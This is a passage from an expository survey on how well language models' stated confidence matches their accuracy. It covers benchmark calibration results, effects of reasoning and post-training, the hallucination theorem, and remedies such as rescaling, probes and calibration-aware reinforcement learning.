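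In the next table, the April 2025 figures come from *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025), and the February 2026 figures come from an encyclopedia entry, *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces Scale AI's results. The last column gives the approximate error each model would have had if it had always stated 100% confidence.

| Model | Results from | Accuracy | Calibration error in points | Error if always 100% confident |
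|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | April 2025 | 8% | 83 | 92 |
| o3-mini | April 2025 | 13% | 80 | 87 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 18% | 57 | 82 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 20% | 34 | 80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | 24% | 67 | 76 |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 32% | 49 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34% | 46 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 46% | 50 | 54 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a much lower calibration error than o1, but nearly all of the improvement comes from answering more questions correctly. Its calibration was only slightly better than if it had claimed certainty on every answer. Accuracy on the exam has risen considerably since February 2026, which would lower the calibration error even if models were as overconfident as before.

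The low error for o3 is also weak evidence that its confidence tracks its accuracy. When Han and colleagues replaced its confidence figures with random numbers from 0 to 100, the error rose from 34 to 36, which was not a significant difference. They saw no strong relationship between its confidence and its accuracy. Its error was lower than that of earlier models because it spread its confidence figures more evenly and so stated lower numbers on average, which reduces the error on any test where most answers are wrong.

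The same caution made o3 look worse on easy problems. It got 96.7% of the school-level mathematics problems in GSM8K right, but its average confidence was only 84%. When Han and colleagues also asked it to explain its confidence figure, its calibration error fell from 24 points to 9, even though it gave no explanation. Confidence did vary somewhat with difficulty, since the OpenAI models all had lower average confidence on the exam than on GSM8K.

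Two features of the exam make overconfidence look larger than it would on ordinary questions. Contributors could submit only questions that several leading models had failed, so the exam has the same bias as SimpleQA. Some of the answer key may also be wrong. According to the encyclopedia entry, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's makers partly replicated this finding.

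### Does longer reasoning help?

Longer reasoning seems to improve calibration when it also leads to better answers. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly, calibration error rose by much more, and the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

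One plausible reason is that a model can work out a physics problem step by step but can't derive an obscure date it never learned. More reasoning then produces more arguments for its guess without new evidence. Mei and colleagues give the example of a model asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra. It reasoned from the two men's biographies to 1961 and stated 75% confidence, but the right answer was 1969.

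The researchers then gave the written reasoning to a model in a new session and asked it to find flaws and state its own confidence in the answer. In the Serra example, the stated confidence fell to 20%. This review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The most critical versions of the prompt helped most on SimpleQA, where the models had been badly overconfident. On easier questions, too much criticism can cause underconfidence.

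Other results suggest that some reasoning is better than very little, but the benefit levels off. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high. Podolak and Verma found that a short stretch of reasoning improved stated confidence, even on factual questions. This is compatible with the SimpleQA result, because they compared a little reasoning with none and measured discrimination, while Mei and colleagues compared different amounts of reasoning and measured calibration.

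### Abstention in the newest models

The most widely reported figures for the newest models are about how often they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The original version, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions, and its prompt included an instruction to answer only if confident. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer scores zero.

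In that first version, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best score was 4.8. Artificial Analysis acknowledged that a program that declined every question would have come fourth. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads version 1.1 with a net score of 67, even though the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. It gets 79% of the questions right and so gets about 12% wrong. Of its answers that are clearly right or clearly wrong, about 87% are right.

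Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct:

rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

Claude Fable 5.2 misses 21% of the questions, either by answering wrongly or by declining to answer. It answers wrongly on about 12% of all questions, so wrong answers make up about 57% of its misses. For Gemini 4 Carbon, they make up 4%. Similarly, the earlier Claude Fable 5 led on accuracy and net score but, according to *Behold Mythos!*, ranked only 15th by how rarely models answered wrongly instead of declining.

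This rate measures how willing a model is to decline, not how well calibrated it is. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 90% confidence in its answers to 80 questions and 30% in its answers to another 20. If it answers everything, it gets 78 right and 22 wrong, and its rate is 100%. If it answers only when its confidence is above 50%, it gets 72 right and 8 wrong and declines 20, for a rate of 29%. If it requires more than 95%, it declines everything and its rate is zero. Its confidence in each answer is the same in all three cases. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8%, so a low rate does not require broad knowledge.

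Developers report similar measures of abstention. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model declines closed-book factual questions less often than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. These results help someone choose between the two models, but they don't show how often an answer given with 90% confidence is right.

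Calibration results are harder to find. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in nine sets of model reports, all of which included dozens of other test results. The reports came from both open-weight and closed developers, including DeepSeek, Qwen and OLMo. Evidence on calibration therefore comes mainly from outside researchers, whose studies often appear after newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

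### What carries over from one test to another

Good calibration on one test does not guarantee it on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench, but its calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam was close to that of a model that always states full confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident throughout ConfidenceBench, yet its calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam was 46 points. Differences between models can be more consistent across tests. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on ConfidenceBench, and its stated confidence was also closer to its accuracy when Wang and colleagues tested both models on SimpleQA.

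Larger models also did better among the base models of 2022 and on SimpleQA. On ConfidenceBench, the larger model in each family had the better Brier score, though part of this may reflect higher accuracy. Newer models are less reliably better, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the earlier Gemini 2.5 models.

Older and newer studies may disagree about whether calibration worsens on harder tasks because they measure confidence differently. Kadavath and colleagues used a base model's probabilities for lettered options and found no link between accuracy and calibration across tasks. Mei and colleagues used the stated confidence of reasoning models and found that calibration error rose sharply as accuracy fell, with correlations from −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to −1 for Gemini. Each correlation is based on only five tests, and the two studies also used different models and questions.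 Still, the contrast is consistent with the idea that on hard questions, stated confidence stays high while option probabilities spread out.

The choice of signal mattered less when Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence and option probabilities in GPT-4o and two Llama models. Calibration errors were similar, and stated confidence was often slightly better. However, the models had written out their reasoning first, so the option probabilities measured something different from those in the 2022 study. Once a model has written "the answer should be C", its final answer is very likely to be C, whether or not the reasoning was good.

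Calibration also varies by language, though the evidence for this is older. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, tested models with up to 7 billion parameters, including LLaMA 2, and found them poorly calibrated in languages other than English. Adding a small number of cheaply translated examples during training or a later correction step improved calibration. Today's leading models are far larger and may do better, but English results alone can't show that.

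## Why do models overstate their confidence, and can training correct it?

Pre-training rewards a base model for accurate probabilities, which tends to calibrate it on multiple-choice questions. Most post-training instead rewards answers that are correct or that people like, and overconfidence usually grows. Several remedies reduce overconfidence, though most work best on questions like those used to develop them.

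### Why a base model tends to be calibrated

Pretraining penalizes a base model by −ln p for each token of its training text, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. This penalty is the logarithmic score described above, which is proper. When the text contains an exam question with lettered options followed by the letter of the answer, the penalty on that letter directly scores the model's confidence in the answer.

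Suppose a model gives 70% to its preferred option on many two-option questions, and that option is right 60% of the time. Its average penalty is −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3), or about 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would cut the penalty to 0.673. Training changes the model to reduce the penalty, so it tends to close such gaps. Kalai and colleagues make the same argument by imagining that every model probability above some threshold is multiplied by a common factor and the total is rescaled to 1. The rate at which this changes the penalty equals the model's calibration gap at that threshold, so the penalty can't be at a minimum until the gap is zero.

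The argument is limited because the penalty depends on how well the model predicts text, not on whether the text is true. If most web pages give the same wrong answer, a model can predict them well and still be confidently wrong.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extends the argument to short free-text answers, measuring confidence by how often a model's sampled answers agree. If a model gives its most likely answer 70% of the time when 60% would be accurate, it has to make every wording of that answer less likely, starting from the first token. It can do this only if it can predict its answer before it starts writing, which is easy for a one-word answer and hard when a long chain of reasoning comes first. The researchers fully proved only one step of this explanation, but its predictions held up in tests of models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base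 models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Post-trained models were not reliably well calibrated in either case.

### What post-training changes

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. On part of the MMLU exam questions, the expected calibration error of the probabilities the model gave the answer options rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so a loss of knowledge doesn't explain the change. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but later studies of open models have found the same pattern.

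*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It tested each post-trained model both with a plain prompt and in the usual chat format, which labels text as the user's or the assistant's. The table gives the average calibration error on MMLU in percentage points. This error takes into account the confidence given to all four options, not just the chosen one.

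| Source of confidence | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | 6 | 19 | 22 |
| P(True) | 10 | 27 | 29 |
| Stated percentage | 39 | 55 | 61 |
| Stated phrase, "very low" to "very high" | 34 | 45 | 50 |

Post-training raised accuracy by about four points but tripled the error of the option probabilities, and the chat format increased that error slightly more. The table also shows that the good calibration of base models does not extend to percentages they write out. The logarithmic penalty gives no reason to expect that it would, because a percentage in the training text usually describes some writer's confidence, and the penalty only trains the model to predict what that writer put.

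Rewarding a model for right answers can damage its calibration. Suppose a model gives 60% to option A and 40% to option B, and both figures are accurate. If it picks its answers at random in those proportions, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always answers A, it is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. The logarithmic penalty would have counteracted this change. Supervised fine-tuning keeps that penalty, and in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* it harmed calibration less than direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

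Preference tuning can also reward confidence directly. Leng and colleagues (2025, cited in Sanz-Guerrero et al.) found that the reward models it uses often score confident responses higher, whether or not they are right.

### Why ordinary marking rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame overconfidence on the tests developers try to do well on. Most tests give no points for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so by the break-even rule above, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that says so. They checked ten widely used tests, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below an answer with made-up details.

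"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that adding a few special tests for false statements won't help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing, and that the main tests should penalise errors. The paper argues from incentives and does not include an experiment that trains the same model under two marking schemes. Developers can also resist the incentive to guess, since some current models have low rates of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience.

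The argument also explains guessing better than it explains overconfident percentages. Someone asked for a stranger's birthday could name a date and add that it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Ordinary marking would give this response the same score as the date alone, so it does not penalize inaccurate percentages, but it does not itself push them upwards.

### Must a calibrated model produce falsehoods?

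Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated base model will produce some false statements even with perfect training data. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. In their simplified setting, each training document contains at most one such fact, every fact is true, and the model writes without a prompt.

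The proof relies on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the facts in a large sample appear exactly once, then about 20% of the facts in new text will be ones the sample didn't contain. A model that matches the distribution of real text must therefore put about 20% of its probability on statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and false ones usually far outnumber true ones, so most of what it generates there will be false. With at least 99% probability over training sets, and provided that no unseen fact is much likelier than the rest, the simplest version of the theorem gives

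rate of false statements ≥ M − C − 300 F/H − 7/√n.

M is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, C is the model's miscalibration, F/H is the ratio of true statements to possible false ones, and n is the number of documents. If n is one million, M is 20%, C is zero and F/H is negligible, at least 19.3% of the statements must be false.

Here, "calibrated" means that statements the model generates with a given probability appear about that often in real text. This differs from its meaning in the rest of this subject because it concerns the distribution of texts, not how sure the model says it is. A model could meet the theorem's condition, generate many false statements and mark every one as doubtful. Kalai and Vempala reprint the GPT-4 comparison as consistent with their account, but note that it measures calibration on a multiple-choice test, not the kind they study.

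The main objection to the title is that a useful model need not satisfy this condition. Kalai and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper, describe a system that never makes a false statement because it answers only from a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It does not match the distribution of real text, but any confidence it stated could still be accurate. They conclude that falsehoods are inevitable only for base models.

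The theorem also covers fewer errors than the title suggests. It doesn't explain why a model would get arithmetic wrong or invent titles for articles that appear many times in its training data. Even for birthdays, the 2023 formula proves nothing, because each person has only 364 possible false birthdays and the term 300 F/H alone comes to 0.82. The 2025 paper replaces this term with one of about 0.005 for birthdays, and also accounts for prompts and "I don't know" answers.

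### Answers presented as the model's own

The chat format also affects confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same question and answer, with the answer either as the assistant's earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They then asked how likely the answer was to be right, and repeated this for all four options of each MMLU question. The table shows how many percentage points higher the models' confidence was when the answer appeared as their own.

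| Source of confidence | Confidence, six open models | Calibration error, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | Calibration error, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +16 | +10 | +8 | +8 |
| Stated percentage | +18 | +18 | +11 | +9 |
| Stated phrase | +27 | +26 | +22 | +11 |

The size of the effect varied widely. With stated phrases, Qwen3-30B was 46 points more confident in answers presented as its own, while the larger Llama model was only 2.5 points more confident. Flattery of the user would produce the opposite effect.

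Some of the extra confidence on MMLU may be reasonable. These models choose the right option on 58% to 83% of the questions, so a chat history in which the model chose B is evidence for B. But the histories here were false, because the experimenters had inserted every option in turn. Almost anything that lowered confidence would also have improved calibration, because three quarters of the options were wrong and the confidence given to the four options added up to well over 100%. The percentage prompts also differed in wording, with "your answer" in one arrangement and "the answer" in the other.

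Tests that don't list answer options are more convincing. On GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU with short free-text answers, average confidence was 8 to 20 points higher for answers presented as the model's own. Calibration error was also 6 to 18 points higher, so the extra confidence was unwarranted. A simple remedy is to paste the model's answer into a new user message before asking how likely it is to be right.

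### The internal signal and the stated figure

A model's activations can be a better guide to its accuracy than the confidence percentage it writes. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model attempt each question 50 times, then trained a probe to predict the share of right answers from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual share. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

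Each probe corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the two probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the model's stated confidence seems to come from a part of its activity that is largely unrelated to its chance of being right.

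Miao and Ungar then compared a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating with one that also asked the model to solve the problem in the same reply. For each prompt, they found two directions in the model's internal activity. One separated high stated confidence from low, and the other separated questions the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong. With the rating alone, the similarity between the two directions reached +0.26. With the combined prompt, it was negative in every layer and fell as low as −0.63, so activity associated with high stated confidence was also associated with low accuracy.

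They call this "reasoning contamination", but the evidence does not fully support the name. The combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution, so the model had not yet done any reasoning when it wrote the number. The result shows that asking for both tasks changes the internal signals, but not what happens in the more common arrangement, where a model solves a problem and then rates its answer. The two similarity figures also come from a single base model. A probe can succeed by recognising which kinds of question are hard, as the earlier Qwen2.5 comparison showed, so its success does not necessarily mean that the model has self-knowledge.

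To correct this, they added a multiple of the stated-confidence direction to the model's activations, scaled for each question so that the model's stated confidence would match the probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, this lowered calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. They calculated these errors by comparing averages over 50 ratings and 50 attempts per question, so the results are not comparable with errors for single answers. A developer with access to the activations could instead show users the probe's estimate directly.

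### Rescaling the figures afterwards

Post-hoc rescaling leaves the model unchanged and corrects its confidence figures. The simplest version is temperature scaling. A model computes a raw score z for each option before turning the scores into probabilities, and temperature scaling divides every score by a number T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

With two options and T = 2, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%, and 99% becomes 91%. The options stay in the same order, so the model's answer doesn't change. Platt scaling takes any confidence score s, including a stated percentage, and converts it to 1 / (1 + exp(−(as + b))). In both methods, an experimenter collects answers, marks them, and picks the values of T, or of a and b, that make the corrected confidences best fit the results.

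These corrections can work very well on the questions they were made for. In one comparison in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), temperature scaling with marked answers reduced calibration error from 21.8 to 4.1 percentage points. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports average errors below 5 points on most of its tests after a fitted correction. However, GPT-4o gave a raw confidence of exactly 100% on 22.7% of MMLU questions in that paper. No rescaling can separate right from wrong among these answers, because they all have the same score.

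The correction also has to be fitted to the same kind of task it will be used on. Suppose the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right 75% of the time on trivia and 90% of the time on arithmetic. A correction fitted to trivia lowers 90% to 75%, which makes the model's confidence accurate on trivia but 15 points too low on arithmetic.

The 2025 paper on pre-trained models describes a way to choose the temperature T without marked answers. The method adjusts the post-trained model's confidence to match the base model's on questions where both give the same answer. It leaves out questions where they disagree, because the two confidences then refer to different answers. The method relies on the base model being well calibrated, so any error in the base model's confidence carries over into the correction.

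### Rewarding honest confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* instead changes what reinforcement learning rewards. Its method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence p. Its reward is

R = y − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer's true probability of being right is q, the expected Brier penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), as the proof above showed, so the expected reward is

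q − (p − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (p − q)².

Any gap between p and q lowers the expected reward, so the model does best when they are equal. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance. If the model states these probabilities as its confidence, the expected reward is 0.36 for the first answer and 0.09 for the second. Claiming 100% confidence in the first answer would reduce its expected reward to 0.20. Under a reward for correctness alone, the first answer's expected reward is 0.60 whatever confidence the model states.

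The squared term weakens the incentive to improve on very hard questions. Raising an answer's chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the ordinary reward but only 0.0075 to the reward with the squared term.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each needing facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack information it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar sets of questions covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Errors in the table are in percentage points.

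| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Unfamiliar: error | Unfamiliar: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40% | 53 | 0.54 | 53% | 40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63% | 37 | 0.50 | 54% | 46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63% | 7 | 0.66 | 54% | 24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62% | 3 | 0.69 | 56% | 21 | 0.68 |

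The model trained with the correctness reward had the same calibration error on HotpotQA as it would have had by stating 100% confidence every time. RLCR nearly eliminated the error there, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR halved the base model's error, but the remaining 21 points are a lot for someone who takes the percentages at face value. The RLCR-trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

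The reward mattered more than the extra reasoning about uncertainty. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip its analysis, its error rose to 9 points on HotpotQA and 26 on the unfamiliar sets. The model trained only for correctness still had errors of 34 and 39 points when they had it write such an analysis. Results were similar in a second experiment, with training on mathematics. RLCR's error was 10 points on mathematics and 25 elsewhere, compared with 26 and 49 for the model trained only for correctness.

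### Starting from a narrow range of figures

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence figures that a model produces, so it has few chances to reward low confidence if the model rarely states it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* shows that before calibration training, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems, even though many of their answers were wrong.

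The paper proves that training pushes the model towards any confidence figure in proportion to how often the model already states it. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model says 95% in 99 of 100 attempts and 50% in the other. Saying 50% has a much better expected score, but training pushes the model towards it only about a sixteenth as strongly as it would if the model said 50% in one attempt out of five. RLCR lowered the calibration error of Qwen3-8B, but mostly by changing which few high numbers the model used. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

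The researchers' solution is a round of supervised fine-tuning, called CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% are right, the target is 80% for the right answers and 30% for the wrong ones, so the average target across all 50 is 60%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each target level, so that it learns to state low confidence as well as high. It learns the confidence figures from all the examples, but learns the reasoning and answers only from examples where the answer is right.

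They tested this preparation with RLCR and four other methods. CoCA, DCPO and C3RL also reward right answers and good confidence figures together, while ReDoubt first trains for right answers and then adjusts only the confidence. All training in this comparison used Qwen3-8B and mathematics problems. The unfamiliar questions were mostly trivia and reading comprehension. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points.

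| Method | Mathematics: alone | Mathematics: with preparation | Unfamiliar: alone | Unfamiliar: with preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 14 | 9 | 31 | 18 |
| ReDoubt | 17 | 14 | 24 | 19 |
| CoCA | 20 | 19 | 24 | 19 |
| DCPO | 12 | 10 | 32 | 17 |
| C3RL | 28 | 14 | 48 | 17 |

The untrained model's errors were 34 and 47 points, so C3RL alone did not help on unfamiliar questions. The preparation helped every method, and average accuracy rose slightly. On unfamiliar questions, most of the improvement came from more suitable levels of confidence. The models became only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising by 0.01 to 0.05.

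### Where the answer key comes in

All these remedies depend on an answer key at some stage. Temperature and Platt scaling normally use graded answers to fit the correction, and Miao and Ungar use them to train their probe. RLCR needs a grade for every answer the model gives during training. On HotpotQA, a program graded each answer by checking whether it exactly matched the key. CalibSFT needs 50 graded answers per question before reinforcement learning begins.

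Two of the remedies, moving the answer into the user's message and matching the base model's confidence, can be applied without an answer key. But their developers still used questions with known answers to test whether they worked. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues leave open whether models are similarly overconfident on more subjective tasks, where it is less clear what counts as correct. Miao and Ungar note that their probe would need a different training target for open-ended writing, because it is trained on the share of attempts that are correct.

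## Why does scoring confidence become hard when no answer key exists?

A calibration score compares a model's confidence with a verdict on its answer, and open-ended tasks can make either one unreliable. It may be unclear what the model is confident about, competent people may disagree about the verdict, and the checker may make mistakes. Any of these problems can make a well-calibrated model look badly calibrated, and some can make an overconfident model look well calibrated.

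### What a calibration score needs from a task

To supply usable confidence figures and verdicts, a task has to offer four things:

- A definite claim. "80%" has to be the probability that some particular statement is true, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia".
- An agreed verdict. People who know the facts have to agree on whether the claim is right.
- An accurate and affordable checker. A person or program has to reach a verdict on every answer without making many mistakes.
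- Many comparable items. A single verdict is almost no evidence of calibration.

SimpleQA meets all four requirements because its writers excluded questions that didn't. Suppose instead that a tenant asks a model how to handle a dispute with a landlord, and it replies with a page of advice and 80% confidence. The 80% could apply to any one of the page's several recommendations or to the page as a whole. Two housing lawyers might prefer different courses of action, and each would charge a fee to review the advice. The outcome of the dispute would provide only one result, from a case unlike most others.

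Few tasks fail on every count, and the possible remedies depend on which requirement is missing.

### Several right answers

Suppose a model is asked many times to name a river in France, and it names the Seine, Loire, Rhône, Garonne and Dordogne equally often. Every answer is right, so its accuracy is 100%. But if confidence is measured by how often the model gives the same answer, each river gets only 20%, and the model looks underconfident by 80 points. A model that guesses evenly among five rivers when only one is right would also get 20%, and in that case the figure would match its accuracy. Agreement between answers is therefore not enough to distinguish the two cases.

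Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, measured this effect with MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions on six subjects, including awards, political offices and rivers. Each question has one, two, four or six right answers, and most of the facts come from the database Wikidata. The questions follow fixed templates, such as asking for one person who received a certain award between two dates. Widening the range of dates adds right answers without changing the kind of knowledge needed.

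The researchers tested 15 ways of measuring confidence on nine models. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-70B.

| | 1 right answer | 2 right answers | 4 right answers | 6 right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48% | 55% | 60% | 62% |
| Sampled agreement | 51% | 49% | 40% | 36% |
| P(True) | 79% | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| Stated confidence | 95% | 95% | 93% | 92% |

The questions become easier as the number of right answers grows, but confidence falls on every measure shown. Sampled agreement goes from 3 points too high to 26 points too low. Stated confidence falls only slightly, and it goes from 47 points too high to 31 points too high because accuracy rises. Agreement is therefore much better calibrated on single-answer questions, but on questions with six answers the two measures have errors of similar size in opposite directions.

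Agreement fell almost three times as much for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model as for the 8-billion one. Wang, Ni and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's broader knowledge, which lets it alternate among, for example, six prize-winners when the smaller model can name only two. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

Their remedy is to add up the token probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of using the share of the most common one. In the river example, five answers with a probability of 20% each would give a total of 100%. On a mixture of all four question types, this raised AUROC slightly, from 0.753 for sampled agreement to 0.767. The researchers scored only discrimination, so the result doesn't show that the totals match accuracy. The method also assumes that answers to which the model assigns a high probability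 are right. If a model divides its attempts equally between a right river and a wrong one, the total is still close to 100%, although half its answers are wrong.

An answer key is also harder to write when a question has several right answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues point out that the key must list all of them, or a model loses credit for a valid answer. If the key in the example left out the Dordogne, the model's measured accuracy would be 80%, and a justified claim of 100% confidence would look 20 points too high. Ten experts checked MACE's facts by hand to prevent this, which they could do because the subjects were narrow. The researchers say nobody could list every right answer to a request such as "Tell me a great scientist in 2025".

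### What "80% sure" means for an essay

An essay is usually good to some degree rather than simply right or wrong. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* that a single confidence figure for a long answer is therefore ambiguous. A figure of 80% could mean an 80% chance that the answer is entirely correct, or it could express certainty that the answer is 80% correct.

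Suppose a teacher marks essays from 1 to 5, and one essay has a 10% chance of a 1, 10% of a 2, 20% of a 3, 40% of a 4 and 20% of a 5. A model that knew these probabilities could report its confidence in several ways.

| Repair | What the model would report | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Set a pass mark | 80% if the pass mark is 3, or 60% if it is 4 | The difference between a near miss and a disaster |
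| Predict the score | 3.5 out of 5 | How sure the model is of that score |
| Compare ranks only | This essay is likely to be better than that one | Any meaning of the figure on its own |

A pass mark turns the essay into a checkable item, so all the usual scores apply, but the mark is hard to choose. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested several confidence measures on GPT-3.5's answers to trivia questions. A program scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much its wording overlapped with the answer key, and the researchers varied the score at which an answer counted as correct. The probability of the whole answer was the worst measure at separating correct answers from incorrect ones when the threshold was below 0.2, and the best when it was above 0.8. The researchers found no principled way to choose a threshold. Essay marks may be less sensitive to this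 choice than word overlap, but a teacher's pass mark is also a convention.

If the model predicts the score, no threshold is needed. A researcher can then grade the prediction by its squared difference from the actual score, which is smallest on average when the model reports the average score it expects. But an essay equally likely to get a 1 or a 5 has the same expected score as one certain to get a 3, and someone deciding whether to read the essay before sending it out would want to know which it was.

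Huang, Liu and colleagues keep that information by assigning a probability to every possible score. They get these probabilities by having a model grade its own answer repeatedly, or by comparing the answer with other attempts at the same question. For each score, they measure the gap between the probability the model gave it and how often the model's answers received it. This treats the scores as unrelated categories, so predicting a 4 for an essay that gets a 5 counts as a miss, just as predicting a 1 does. They therefore also report the correlation between expected and actual scores.

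Neither method worked well everywhere. Across five models of that time, comparing attempts gave an average calibration error of 18 points on ambiguous factual questions but 65 points on news summaries. Self-grading gave 29 points on the questions and 15 on the summaries. The higher of the two methods' correlations was only 0.47 on the questions and 0.19 on the summaries. GPT-4 supplied most of the "actual" scores, so some of the error may come from its grading.

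Huang, Li and colleagues proposed the rank-only fix, which they call rank-calibration. It requires only that average quality falls as the model's uncertainty rises. For each level of uncertainty, they compare the share of answers that are at least as certain with the share whose expected quality is at least as good. The two shares are equal if the ranking is perfect, and the score is the average gap between them. This method needs no pass mark and works for measures with no upper limit, such as semantic entropy. But like AUROC, it ignores the confidence values themselves, so the imaginary model that gave 99% to its right answers and 95% to its wrong ones would get a perfect score.

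### When people disagree about the verdict

Some questions have a short list of possible answers but no agreement about which is right. One example is judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers usually collect several people's judgements and treat the majority's choice as the answer key. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show that scoring against that key penalises a model for representing the disagreement accurately.

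Suppose 60 of 100 people say that one sentence implies another, and a model gives that answer with 60% confidence. An answer key based on the majority's answer marks the model right. If the model does the same for every pair of sentences with a 60–40 split, all its answers at 60% confidence are marked right, and it looks underconfident by 40 points. To score well, it would have to report 100% confidence, which would no longer reflect that 40 of the 100 people disagreed.

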